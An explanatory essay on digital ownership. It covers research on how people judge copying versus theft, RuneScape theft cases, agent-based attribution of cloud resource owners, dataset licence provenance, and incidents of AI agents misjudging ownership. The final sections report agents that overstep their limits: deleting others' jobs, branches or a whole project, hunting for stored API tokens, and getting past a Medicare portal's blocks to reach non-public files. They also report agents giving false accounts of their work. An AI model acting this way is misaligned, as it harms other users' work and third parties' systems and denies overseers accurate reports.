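The rule "do not take" can also forbid too much. A backup program copies the list every night, and Marta wants it to. A better test is whether someone has made a decision about the list that was Marta's to make. This test forbids what the reader, the assistant and the rival florist did, but it allows the backups because Marta chose to install the program.

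### How people judge digital theft

People generally judge copying more leniently than taking. In a preregistered study, *The development of digital ownership in children*, Lee and Gelman (2022) tested how early this difference appears. The 156 participants were adults and children aged five to ten. They judged how okay it was for a person to download a file she didn't own, such as an e-book, onto her computer, or to put a physical item she didn't own, such as a book, into her bag.

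Both adults and children as young as five judged taking the physical object more harshly than downloading the file. Younger children's ratings of downloading differed from those of adults, but the ratings matched by the age of nine. Some participants may have thought of the download as borrowing, since a person can be free to download an e-book without owning it.

Green and Kugler (2010), in *Community Perceptions of Theft Seriousness*, asked adults to rate how blameworthy a wider range of thefts were and how much punishment each deserved. One set of stories varied the method of theft and another the property stolen. Participants drew sharp distinctions in both sets, although American theft laws often combine these offences and set the punishment largely by the value of the property.

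Green's later book, as summarised by Gray and Jones, reports how 172 new students at Rutgers law school in Newark compared four ways of stealing exam preparation worth $50: taking a printed book, downloading an electronic copy, sneaking into a lecture with empty seats, and sneaking into a full one. Of the students, 56% thought taking the printed book was worse than downloading it, 41% saw no difference, and 3% thought the download was worse.

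Green concluded that ordinary people distinguish sharply between file sharing and genuine theft, but Gray and Jones point to the 44% who thought the download was at least as bad. They argue that attitudes have hardened since about 2000, when the file-sharing service Napster had 38 million registered users, and they attribute much of this to new laws, prosecutions and public campaigns. But people can download songs while thinking it wrong, so comparing Napster's popularity with the answers to Green's question doesn't establish that attitudes changed.

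Green's figures also come from people who had just chosen to study law. That may matter less than it seems, because Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and colleagues (2015), in *"Piracy is not theft!" Is it just students who think so?*, found that students and other people judged unauthorized copying by the same rules.

Other research has found a similar difference. *The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of Americans considered violations of physical property a serious offence, but only 40% thought the same of intellectual property. *Why Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods*, MSI's announcement of a talk by Carey Morewedge, mentions three studies in which people found stealing digital goods less blameworthy than stealing comparable physical goods. It gives only that conclusion, so Green's figures are a better guide to the size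 of the difference.

### Why copying seems less wrong

One explanation is that the owner still has the thing. The law students' views support this, since they thought it worse to sneak into a full lecture than into one with empty seats. The intruder behaves the same way in both cases, but in the full hall he takes a place that someone else would have paid for.

In *Online and physical appropriation*, Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and Hardy (2020) varied the details of short stories to test several possible differences between online piracy and ordinary theft. The victim's actual loss had a particularly strong effect on how people judged the act, especially when the victim lost a physical object.

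Loss doesn't explain all the law students' answers, though. A stolen book and a stolen seat in a full hall were each worth $50, but 67% of the students thought stealing the book was worse. They also thought downloading the electronic copy was worse than taking an empty seat, although neither used up anything the seller could have sold to somebody else. Perhaps it mattered that a downloader can keep the copy and pass it on, while a seat is worth nothing once the lecture ends.

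A copier can also take credit from the creator, even though the creator keeps the file. In one of Darcy and colleagues' stories, John writes a piano piece for his friend Billy's graduation and sends it to Kevin for feedback. Kevin then sends it to Billy and claims to have written it. John still has the music, but Kevin gets the gratitude John hoped for. Darcy and colleagues point out that credit is rivalrous even when ideas are not, because an audience can give full credit for a work only once. They found that even subtle changes in who gained or lost credit affected how people judged plagiarism.

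A different explanation is that people feel less ownership of digital things than of physical ones. Atasoy and Morewedge found that this weaker sense of ownership partly explained why people would pay less for digital goods, and it might also make digital theft seem less serious. Someone who doubts that an e-book could feel like hers may find it hard to be outraged when a thief copies one.

There is little direct evidence for this so far. People in the pricing experiments decided what something was worth to them, whereas an onlooker judging a theft has to consider the victim, often a publisher with no sentimental attachment to the file. Weaker felt ownership also can't explain why the full lecture mattered, since nobody in either hall felt that the seats were theirs. Felt ownership might matter more for personal things. Researchers could ask people to judge a burglar who takes a family's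 only printed photograph and a hacker who removes their only digital one. The family loses the picture either way, so if people still blamed the hacker less, the lack of loss could not be the reason.

People may also be lenient because copying is common and their friends don't object. Darcy and colleagues cite a finding that 51% of European adults and 72% of minors illegally downloaded or streamed something in 2014. According to Live Science's *Illegal Downloading Is OK, College Kids Say*, University of Nebraska researchers asked 200 students about shoplifting CDs and downloading music. Family, friends, fear of getting caught and feeling obliged to obey the law discouraged shoplifting, but most students did not report the same influences on downloading.

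Ignorance of the law can't fully explain this attitude, because people who know the law well can share it. Dariusz Jemielniak and Jérôme Hergueux studied international students on a master's course at Harvard Law School, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Walled Culture's *Top Harvard lawyers don't think making and sharing unauthorised digital copies is theft* (2022) quotes their finding that these lawyers didn't equate digital piracy with physical theft and were generally very tolerant of it. One of them would "never do anything illegal elsewhere".

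Lenient judgments may make a practice common, rather than the reverse. An experiment in Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Do Libraries Give Us the Freedom to Steal?* is more informative because it varied how a man called Steve copied an album but not what the owner lost. Some people read that he downloaded the album without paying, and others that he borrowed the CD from a library and copied it. The second group judged his act significantly less wrong than the first group did, although the centre considers both acts equally unlawful and neither took the original from its owner. People may have associated downloading with piracy and library CDs with legitimate borrowing.

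However, Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and Hardy found that people judge acts very similarly online and offline, and attributed most of the difference to features of the acts themselves. Kukla-Gryz, Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sharing sports broadcasts. Whether the sharing was legal, whether alternatives were available and whether the sharer profited mattered about as much online as offline.

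The lack of loss is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, and it fits the finding that the difference appears at age five, when few children can know much about piracy. Norms seem to explain why people excuse some kinds of copying more readily than others. If people are forgiving because the owner loses nothing, they should be much less forgiving when a digital theft does leave the owner without something.

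### Game items that a thief can take

In September 2007, two youths in the Netherlands stopped a 13-year-old boy on his way home from school and forced him to go to one of their homes. They made him log into the online fantasy game RuneScape and transfer an amulet and a mask to one youth's account (TechnoLlama, *All your loot are belong to us*). Unlike Marta's list, these items left the victim's account when they reached the thief's.

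The defence argued that the items were neither tangible nor material and had no economic value. In January 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction and ordered 144 hours of community service. According to Claims Journal's *Online Game Theft Earns Real-World Conviction* (2012), the court found that the items had value to the boy because of "the time and energy he invested" in winning them.

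Jagex, the company behind RuneScape, still owned the stolen items, and the court did not hold that the boy was their legal owner. But the Dutch offence also covers things in someone's possession. As *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* points out, Jagex therefore lost nothing. When someone steals a copy of an e-book, the owner still has the book, whereas in this case the only person who lost the amulet was a boy who didn't own it.

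The English case, *R v Lakeman*, concerned gold pieces, the currency in a version of the same game. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 Andrew Lakeman, a developer at Jagex, got into 68 players' accounts without permission, removed about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for bitcoin and ordinary money. They put the value at £543,123. Players can earn gold through tasks such as mining and woodcutting, or buy a £6 token from Jagex and trade it to another player for gold. Jagex forbids players to sell gold outside the game, but many do.

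A judge in Cambridge ruled that nobody could steal the game's gold, because its supply was infinite and new players could become rich without taking anything from existing ones. In January 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. It noted that manufacturers can also make as many identical paper clips as they like, yet each clip is still property. The gold counts as property because one player's use of a gold piece prevents anyone else from using it at the same time, and a player who spends or transfers it no longer has it.

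The court held that the gold is property that a person can steal under the Theft Act 1968. It did not decide whether Lakeman had stolen any, which is a matter for a trial, or whether players own their gold in civil law. Under Jagex's terms, game currency is "not your own private property", but the court held that this doesn't settle the criminal question. Under the Act, property belongs to anyone who has possession or control of it, so the same gold can belong to both Jagex and a player. The judges compared the gold with illegal drugs, which one dealer can steal from another even though no court would help the victim get them back.

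The judges limited the ruling to RuneScape gold, because items in other games may work differently. They also distinguished the gold from the data that represents it on Jagex's servers. Someone who copied that data to another computer would have a record of a player's wealth but no gold to spend. By contrast, someone who copies an e-book can read it as well as its owner.

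## How AI agents can work out who owns a digital resource

*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) studied an organization with 73 people in its staff directory and 59,309 cloud resources that somebody might own, such as servers, databases and storage areas. That is about 800 resources per person, so nobody could remember who looks after each one.

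Finding a resource's owner usually becomes urgent when something is wrong. Suppose a security scanner reports that anyone on the internet can open one of a company's databases. An AI agent can investigate the report, but a person still has to decide whether the database is meant to be public and close it if it isn't. Here, "owner" means whoever is responsible for the resource. The company normally has the legal rights to it, but knowing that doesn't help the agent decide whom to contact.

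### Why owner labels are unreliable

The obvious solution is to label the resource with its owner's name. Cloud providers let customers attach tags, short labels such as "Owner: grace@example.com". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the owner tag identifies who is responsible for a resource, typically the technical owner, and suggests a separate tag for a business owner if needed. It warns that tag quality will be low unless companies enforce their tagging rules. The organization that Gilat and colleagues studied did not use the standard owner and team tags.

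A correct tag can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If Grace moves to another team, the server she set up will still have her address on it. Many companies keep a central inventory of their systems, called a configuration management database, but people often fill in its owner fields by hand, so these become outdated too. When Yelp (2021) described its internal ownership service, it listed keeping the records up to date as one of the challenges. In software projects, a "code owners" file can list the people who must review changes, and *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) mentions a GitHub tool that helps keep these files accurate.

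Nobody has to remember to add automatic labels, but they often identify an account instead of a person. AWS can add a "createdBy" tag to some kinds of resource. It says it does this on a best-effort basis, and that the tag may name a role or the root account, the master account for everything a customer has on AWS. If five engineers share an account, its name doesn't show which of them created the resource. If a pipeline created it, the tag names an account used by software.

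*Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a Facebook system that recommended owners for source files, data tables and other software assets. The paper defines an owner as "a set of people who take responsibility for the asset", and notes that the right people to review code may differ from the right people to handle an emergency. Ownesty looked for signs of involvement in the company's logs, such as who had administered a database. It learned which signs mattered from earlier cases in which employees had accepted or rejected a suggested owner.

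Facebook had about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines of one important kind, and their owners changed about 10,000 times in four months. Some of those changes came from a campaign to improve the records, so the figure includes corrections of old mistakes as well as changes made because people switched jobs. An accurate list of owners could still have had thousands of errors four months later.

Ahlgren and colleagues also point out that deciding on an owner is a social process. People typically agree on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, but an engineer whom Ownesty recommends can refuse the job, pass it on or take it to a manager. A system trained on past decisions can therefore learn whom a company tends to hold responsible, which may not be the person who knows the asset best. The paper describes the scale of Ownesty but not how often its recommendations were right.

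### Ownership as a set of people and teams

Gilat and colleagues also treat a resource's owners as a set. They count a person or team as an owner if the organization's records support some relation between them and the resource, then grade that relation. The table shows the grades and their scoring weights, which change when the resource has an explicit owner.

| Relation | What it covers | Weight without an explicit owner | Weight with one |
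|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | Their name or email is on the resource, or a record shows that they created it | – | 1.0 |
| Direct work | They build, change, run or answer for the resource, or for the thing it exists for | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Indirect work | They do this for something around the resource, such as the account it runs in | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relies on it | They use it, build on it or report problems with it | 0.25 | 0 |
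| Peripheral | They have only a weak link to it, such as a mention | 0.1 | 0 |

If a resource has no explicit owner and no one has worked on it directly, indirect work counts as 1.0, because it is the strongest relation anyone has to it.

Whether work on a resource is direct or indirect depends on why the resource exists. If a computer exists to run a database, the engineer who maintains the database does direct work on the computer. The person who administers the whole cloud account does indirect work on the computer and everything else in the account.

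Service accounts, which software uses to run, never count as owners, and neither do people who have left the organization. An agent that finds a service account has to look for the people whose instructions the software was following.

The definition treats creating a resource and maintaining it equally, but the scoring departs from this slightly. If a log shows that someone created a server by hand, that person is an explicit owner and counts for 1.0, while a colleague who has kept it running for three years counts for 0.75.

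### From a pipeline to a person

The test server that a pipeline started from Grace's configuration file shows how an agent can get from a service account to a person. An agent could trace it like this:

1. The cloud provider's log shows that the account "deploy-bot" created the server during pipeline run 318.
2. The pipeline's own log shows that run 318 started because someone added a particular commit to the code.
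3. The code-hosting site shows that the commit came from Grace's login, and that its description mentions a ticket, an entry in the company's task tracker.
4. The ticket shows that Omar asked for the server and that his team uses it for testing.
5. The staff directory matches both logins to people who still work there.

Grace does direct work on the server, and Omar relies on it. The records show that Grace wrote the commit, but her work on the server is an inference. If her commit had only corrected the spacing in a file somebody else wrote, the same records would lead to her, but the inference would be wrong. Gilat and colleagues' system therefore separates facts from inferences in each piece of evidence.

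An agent may also find no record of a resource's creation. The organization's cloud log covered only the last 90 days, so it would not have shown who or what started an older server. The agent would then have to use other clues, such as a name like "payments-api-prod-alb". It could guess from this name that the resource belongs to the payments software, then search tickets and code for "payments".

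Clues to ownership differ between organizations, so the system studies them before it looks at individual resources. Agents propose rules, for example that a certain tag names a code project whose contributors work on the tagged resource. A program tests each rule on the organization's data and accepts it only if it leads to people and works beyond the examples that suggested it. The agents also write a guide to which tags are reliable and which leads don't help find an owner. For each resource, a coordinating agent uses the rules and the guide, and sends other agents to follow open leads in parallel. Fixed rules, rather than the language model's rating of its own answer, determine the system's confidence in each owner.

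### Scoring a set of owners

A system that returns several owners can be partly right, so Gilat and colleagues score it in two ways. Weighted recall measures how much of the known ownership the system found. Weighted precision measures how strong its suggestions were and penalizes unsupported ones. A person is verified if the records confirm their link to the resource, and rejected if the records contradict it or the person isn't a current member of the organization.

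Weighted recall = (total weight of the verified people the system found) / (total weight of all verified people)

Weighted precision = (total weight of the verified people the system found) / (number of verified people it found + number of rejected people it suggested)

Suppose Grace had named the server "omar-test". Omar would then be its explicit owner, with a weight of 1.0. Grace would have 0.75 for direct work, and Helen, who administers the cloud account, would have 0.25 for indirect work. If a system finds Omar and Helen but misses Grace, its weighted recall is:

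(1.0 + 0.25) / (1.0 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 1.25/2 = 62.5%

If it also suggests an engineer who left last year, its weighted precision is:

1.25 / (2 + 1) = 41.7%

Weighted precision is easy to misread because naming correct but weaker owners lowers it. A system that found all three people and nobody else would have 100% recall but only 2/3 = 66.7% precision, while one that returned only Omar would have 100% precision and 50% recall.

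### The test on 100 cloud resources

Gilat and colleagues tested their system on 100 AWS resources of 50 types from one organization. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, which ran on the same language model as their investigating agents. Claude Code received only the resource's identifier and permission to read the organization's live systems, including its tickets and code. It had up to 20 minutes per resource.

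No correct list of owners existed, so the researchers pooled everyone either system had suggested. A language model checked each piece of evidence against the records, and another classified each verified person's relation to the resource. This produced 230 verified person-resource pairs.

| | Specialised system | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted recall | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Weighted precision | 86.6% | 77.4% |
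| Resources with at least one verified owner | 99 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Explicit owners found | 47 of 49 | 48 of 49 |
| Direct workers found | 131 of 141 | 53 of 141 |
| People with weaker links found | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The specialised system and the general-purpose agent both found nearly everyone whose ownership was explicit. The specialised system did better because it found far more of the people who worked on a resource but weren't named on it. Code history was evidence for 46% of the specialised system's verified owners, compared with 2% of the general-purpose agent's. The general-purpose agent could read the code-hosting site but never found an owner through its own searches there.

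The two systems' suggestions were about equally reliable. Of the suggestions that the checks could settle, about 94% of the specialised system's were right (198 verified and 12 rejected), as were about 93% of the general-purpose agent's (130 verified and 10 rejected). The general-purpose agent did relatively better at finding people with weaker links. If every verified person counted equally, recall would be 86% for the specialised system and 57% for the general-purpose agent, a gap of about 30 percentage points instead of 37.

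The specialised system cost 63 cents per resource and the general-purpose agent cost 68 cents. The 63 cents excludes the cost of studying the organization beforehand.

### How much the test shows

All four researchers work for Sola Security, and the specialised system they tested is their own. The comparison also favours that system because the general-purpose agent, Claude Code, never received the definition of ownership used to score its answers. An agent looking for a server's owner might reasonably stop after finding Omar's name, and would then lose marks for missing Grace. The specialised system also had the organization's records already linked. The test can't show how much of its lead came from the definition, the linked records or the way the agents searched. Giving Claude Code a one-page definition and running it again would be an easy way to start finding out.

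The checking is another weakness. The same model verified the evidence and powered both systems' investigations, so it might share their mistakes as a verifier. It checked the facts in each piece of evidence but not the inferences, and ownership often depends on an inference. It gave the right answer in nine calibration cases and 23 borderline cases that people had labelled, but Gilat and colleagues did not measure how often human judges would agree with it on other cases. The scores therefore show how well the suggestions fit the records, and the employees might have given different answers.

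Recall also counts only owners whom at least one system found. An engineer who restarts a server whenever a colleague phones her may leave no ticket or commit, so both systems would miss her. If there were 50 such owners besides the 230, the specialised system's unweighted recall would fall from 86% to 71%, and the general-purpose agent's from 57% to 46%. The specialised system would still be ahead, but both systems' reported recall is probably too high.

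Nobody has yet tested the system on a second organization. In the first, it did just as well on resources where none of its prepared rules applied, with 94% weighted recall. This suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on those rules, though it could still use the guide and the linked records. The organization's records included no configuration management database, so the test doesn't show whether inferring owners works better than maintaining a good list of them.

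### Tracing where data came from

Datasets have a similar labelling problem. People who share datasets on the website Hugging Face can add a licence label, but *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found that over 70% of licences for popular datasets on Hugging Face and GitHub were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face labels it analysed, 66% gave a different category of permitted use from the licence the dataset's author chose, and the label was often more permissive.

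These errors spread as people reuse the data. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Where all three items declared a licence, permissive licences lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence with stricter conditions lasted to the end less than 7% of the time. One popular text-processing model has a permissive label, but nine of the 21 datasets it lists as training data have no declared licence.

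Jewitt and colleagues compared labels rather than legal rights. Courts would have to decide whether a dataset's licence binds every model trained on it, so a missing label isn't always a breach. The researchers could also study only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

An agent can trace a dataset's origins much as it traces a server's. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at LG AI Research that reads a dataset's web page, finds its licence and sources, and repeats this for each source until it finds no more. For 216 datasets, the researchers compared the agent's list of sources with a list that five legal experts had agreed on. They divided the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one, so missing and invented sources both lowered the score. The agent scored 81.0%, and lawyers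 working individually scored 64.2%. The agent took about 53 seconds per dataset, and the lawyers took about 40 minutes.

Kim and colleagues then used the agent on thousands of datasets. The licences of 2,852 datasets seemed to allow commercial use, but only 605 of those datasets still seemed to allow it after the agent had considered their sources. That figure depends on the researchers' scale of legal risk, which gives a dataset the worst score of any of its sources on each criterion, so a single doubtful web page can count against a large collection. They were also testing their own system, but the gap between what a dataset's licence allows and what its sources allow is consistent with what Jewitt and colleagues found by a different method.

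Agents would have less to reconstruct if software recorded provenance as it ran. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes a system that records AI agents' actions in near real time, using an extended version of a standard provenance format. If the pipeline had attached Grace's name and Omar's ticket to the server when it started, an agent could have skipped most of the search. The record would still show only who was involved at the time, so once Grace had changed teams it would be no more useful than an old tag.

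### Whether this is ownership or responsibility

Grace is arguably an owner. The company can't look after a server itself, so it leaves decisions to employees, and the person who runs a resource can often change it or keep others out. On this view, she holds some of an owner's rights on the company's behalf.

But she holds them only as long as the company lets her. The software engineer Haupt (2020), in *Code Ownership*, calls the word "ownership" misleading, partly because an owner in the full sense could destroy the code if she felt like it. Gilat and colleagues' system, like the ownership scores for Windows code, is better described as identifying who is responsible. Their purpose is to get a security problem to the people who should fix it.

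The distinction matters most when an agent wants to delete something. The weights show who should hear about a problem, not who would suffer if the server disappeared. Omar's team could lose months of test results, yet people who only rely on a resource get a weight of at most 0.25, or zero if the resource has an explicit owner. An agent that used the scores to decide whose agreement it needed could leave out the people with the most to lose.

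A list of responsible people also doesn't show what each of them may do. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes authority by the operations someone may perform, the resources they may perform them on and the approvals they need. In one of its examples, a case handler at a bank can make payments directly. In another, the case handler can only request a payment, which a reviewer must approve. Both banks have a case handler and a reviewer working on payments, so a graded list of owners could look identical, but an agent that treated the case handler's word as final would be wrong at the second bank.

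Knowing whom to ask is still useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents that could technically do more on a task than the user had authorized. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because agents could choose when to ask and the more cautious ones may have asked more often. The simulated user always knew the limits of the task and refused any proposal that went beyond them.

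A colleague may not know the limits of their own authority. An agent that searches commits and tickets for someone to ask about deleting a test server might find Grace and Omar. Grace can explain how to rebuild the server, and Omar can say whether his team still needs it, but the decision might belong to the head of the research department, which pays for it. The search could miss her because she has never written a commit or opened a ticket about the server.

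## What AI agents do when they misjudge ownership

Some agents act without first looking for an owner. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such mistakes, adapted from the company's log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". A job is a task, such as training a model, that someone submits to a cluster of shared computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant a different job, and that this one could have been somebody else's.

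The agent's cue was the name. Names are weak evidence of ownership, because colleagues who do similar work often choose similar ones. The missing cue was who had submitted the job, which clusters normally record. Suppose Omar has been working with an agent on a script called "train_test" and tells it to cancel his job. The list of jobs might look like this:

| Number | Name | Submitted by | Running for |
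|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | train-test | grace | 31 hours |
| 4480 | night-run | omar | 2 hours |
| 4483 | plots | carl | 5 minutes |

An agent that judges ownership by name will cancel Grace's job, and she will lose 31 hours of work unless her program saved its progress. Comparing the "submitted by" column with Omar's login would show that only night-run is his.

That check works because Omar has only one job. If he had two, the column would show that both were his but not which one he meant, and the agent would have to ask him. If everyone submitted jobs through a shared account, the column wouldn't show whose they were, just as "deploy-bot" didn't show who owned the test server.

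### A colleague's branch and a found token

Anthropic also warns that an agent may mistake someone else's branch for its own. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and programmers often start one for each task. An agent could make this mistake if it created a branch early in a session and later found another with a similar name. Git records who wrote each commit on a branch but not who created the branch, so the agent would need its own list of the branches it had made. It would also need to check whether anyone else had since added commits to them.

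In a related incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on a remote server, which colleagues can usually access too, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Age is also poor evidence that nobody wants a branch, because one left unchanged for three months could belong to someone on parental leave.

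Another agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching the computer's settings for other API tokens, secret strings of characters that let a program into an account. Its cue was access, since a token generally works for whoever has it. The agent didn't know what each token was for, but it could have asked the user.

All the tokens may have belonged to that user, so the agent could have been right about who owned them and still have exceeded its authorization. Sam would have done the same if he had used Ruth's password to read her old emails.

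### What 290 public reports show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent work without approval.) Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub pages where people report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents in which somebody suffered confirmed harm, 49 were exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

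Of the incidents and exploits, 39% involved deletion, 44% involved writing (such as replacing real content with invented data), and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases caused permanent loss. The user lost everything affected in 23% and part of it, such as work not yet committed to Git, in 17%.

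These figures include much more than mistakes about ownership. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. That was a typing mistake, not a misjudgment about whose files they were. Harm outside the project also isn't necessarily harm to other people, because most files on a person's laptop are her own.

"Wrong scope", the category closest to ownership, contains 50 of the 290 reports. In these, the model understood the task but did more than the user had asked. In one, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The user's rule was sensible, but the agent failed to apply it. Perhaps the agent had no reliable list of its own files, in which case a better list would help, or perhaps it had one and ignored it.

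Users can't count on the agent to notice such a mistake. In the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. The remaining 11% gave false accounts of what had happened, such as invented test results.

Public reports can't show how often agents make these mistakes, because nobody has counted all the errors or all the times an error could have happened. The 158 incidents would be about one in 6,300 sessions if they came from a million sessions, but about one in 630,000 if they came from 100 million. The true number is certainly higher than 158, since many people who lose a file don't write about it and some never notice.

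The reports aren't a random sample of errors either. Someone whose agent erased a hard drive is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent changed a date in a spreadsheet, so deletion may be overrepresented. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Microsoft's Copilot also don't show which is safer, because one product may have more users, or users who complain more. A controlled test can produce a rate, but only for the tasks it includes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, without a permission check, one model safely completed 29.7% of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks.

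### The Medicare statistics portal

An agent can also open files it has no right to open, even when their owner is obvious. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, researchers and academics typically use the portal to get aggregate data, which combine many people's records. The portal blocked the agent from some information, but the agent got in anyway and reached both public and non-public files.

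In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said that a review had found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how those models behave.

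No patient is known to have been affected. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". It fell mainly on Services Australia, whose staff had to investigate the breach and strengthen the system. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the delay left Prime Minister Anthony Albanese deeply disappointed. His government later accepted all the recommendations of a review, including one that AI companies must report such incidents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

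The agent's mistake was to treat whatever it could reach as something it was permitted to open. The portal was open to the public, but only for the statistics it published. Anyone may walk into a public library, but that doesn't entitle them to search the librarian's desk, even if it is unlocked. Being better at identifying owners would not have helped the agent, since Services Australia's internal files clearly didn't belong to OpenAI. A rule against taking other people's things would not have helped much either, because the agency kept every file.

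The agent also had evidence that it lacked permission. Albanese said there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'". Some error messages mean only that a website is busy, and trying again an hour later is then reasonable. But looking for another way in is reasonable only if the visitor has some other reason to think the owner would allow it.

### Developers' rules about other people's things

Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve every command. Its default rules forbid the agent to modify shared resources or jobs that it didn't create, search stored credentials for one that works, or send data to a service the user never specified. They allow it to add to the branch it is working on and install software that the project already lists.

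Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more general. It asks Claude to stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do, as a good professional would, and to be especially careful before destructive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also tells agents to keep to an agreed scope, but it puts more weight on making actions easy to reverse, for example by backing up a folder before changing it.

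Both documents have separate guidance for creative works, under which the model should respect creators' rights while still being helpful. The separation makes sense because an agent allowed to delete a user's copy of an article might still have no right to republish it.

For files and accounts, the rules depend mostly on what the user has authorized, not on who owns the thing. That works for the found tokens, where the user may have owned everything, but less well when the user authorizes something that isn't theirs to authorize. Omar could tell the agent to cancel job 4471 by number, but the job would still be Grace's. The rule about jobs the agent didn't create would protect her job. Read literally, it would also stop the agent from canceling Omar's own job when he asks, because the agent didn't create that one either. The agent still has to check who submitted each job to tell them apart.

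### Recording what the agent made

If an agent had a complete list of the files it had created, a simple program could follow the instruction "delete only your own files" without judging ownership. The agent might still not be allowed to delete everything on the list, since it would include finished work such as Nadia's table, but the rest of the project would be safe.

The list should be kept outside the agent's conversation with the user, preferably by the software that runs the agent's commands. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an instruction was lost from the model's context, the text it can take into account, when the software shortened a long session. A list in the conversation could be lost the same way. A script the agent starts may also create hundreds of files that the agent never names, which is another reason for the software to keep the list.

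Keeping a list of the files an agent created takes little effort, but the list is better suited to deciding what the agent may delete than what it may edit. Fixing a bug nearly always means editing a file somebody else wrote, so an agent allowed to touch only its own files would be almost useless.

### Leaving other people's changes alone

People often edit a file while an agent is working on it. The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, reported that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. In training, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

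Suppose an agent changes ten lines of Nadia's script, and she then corrects a refund rate in the same file. The tests fail, and the agent decides to start again. Restoring the whole file to its earlier version would also remove her correction, so the agent should undo only its own ten lines. It can tell its edits from hers by comparing the current file with the version it last saved. The owner field doesn't help, because it is "nadia" whoever made the edit.

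The drawback is that if Nadia's edit broke the tests, an agent that isn't allowed to change it can't finish the task alone and has to stop and explain the problem to her. That interruption is probably worth it, because Nadia can easily fix her own mistake once she knows about it, but she may not notice for weeks that the agent has restored the old refund rate.

### Asking when the owner is unclear

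A question to Omar might take him 30 seconds to answer, and cancelling the wrong job would cost 31 hours. If his answer would prevent the mistake, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is greater than:

30 seconds / 31 hours = 30/111,600 = about 1 in 3,700

But Omar spends the 30 seconds, while Grace would lose the 31 hours, so a user who thinks only of his own time will want the agent to ask less often than it should.

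The calculation also leaves out how each question affects the way people answer later ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But Zhong and colleagues found that 80 of their 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session.

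The way people work with agents makes constant approval even harder. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Anthropic's product. Kai Zhou, of the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions running at once. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m., so he could not have approved many of its actions. The article appeared on Anthropic's product blog, so the customers interviewed are probably more satisfied than most.

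Even these enthusiasts still check some actions themselves. Zhou reviews what the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, of the software company Gusto, manually approves each step when he works on live systems. Evan Magnussen, of Garner Health, has set the agent not to message other people without his approval. They seem to focus their checks on actions that affect others or could do serious damage, which is also where a mistake about ownership would matter most.

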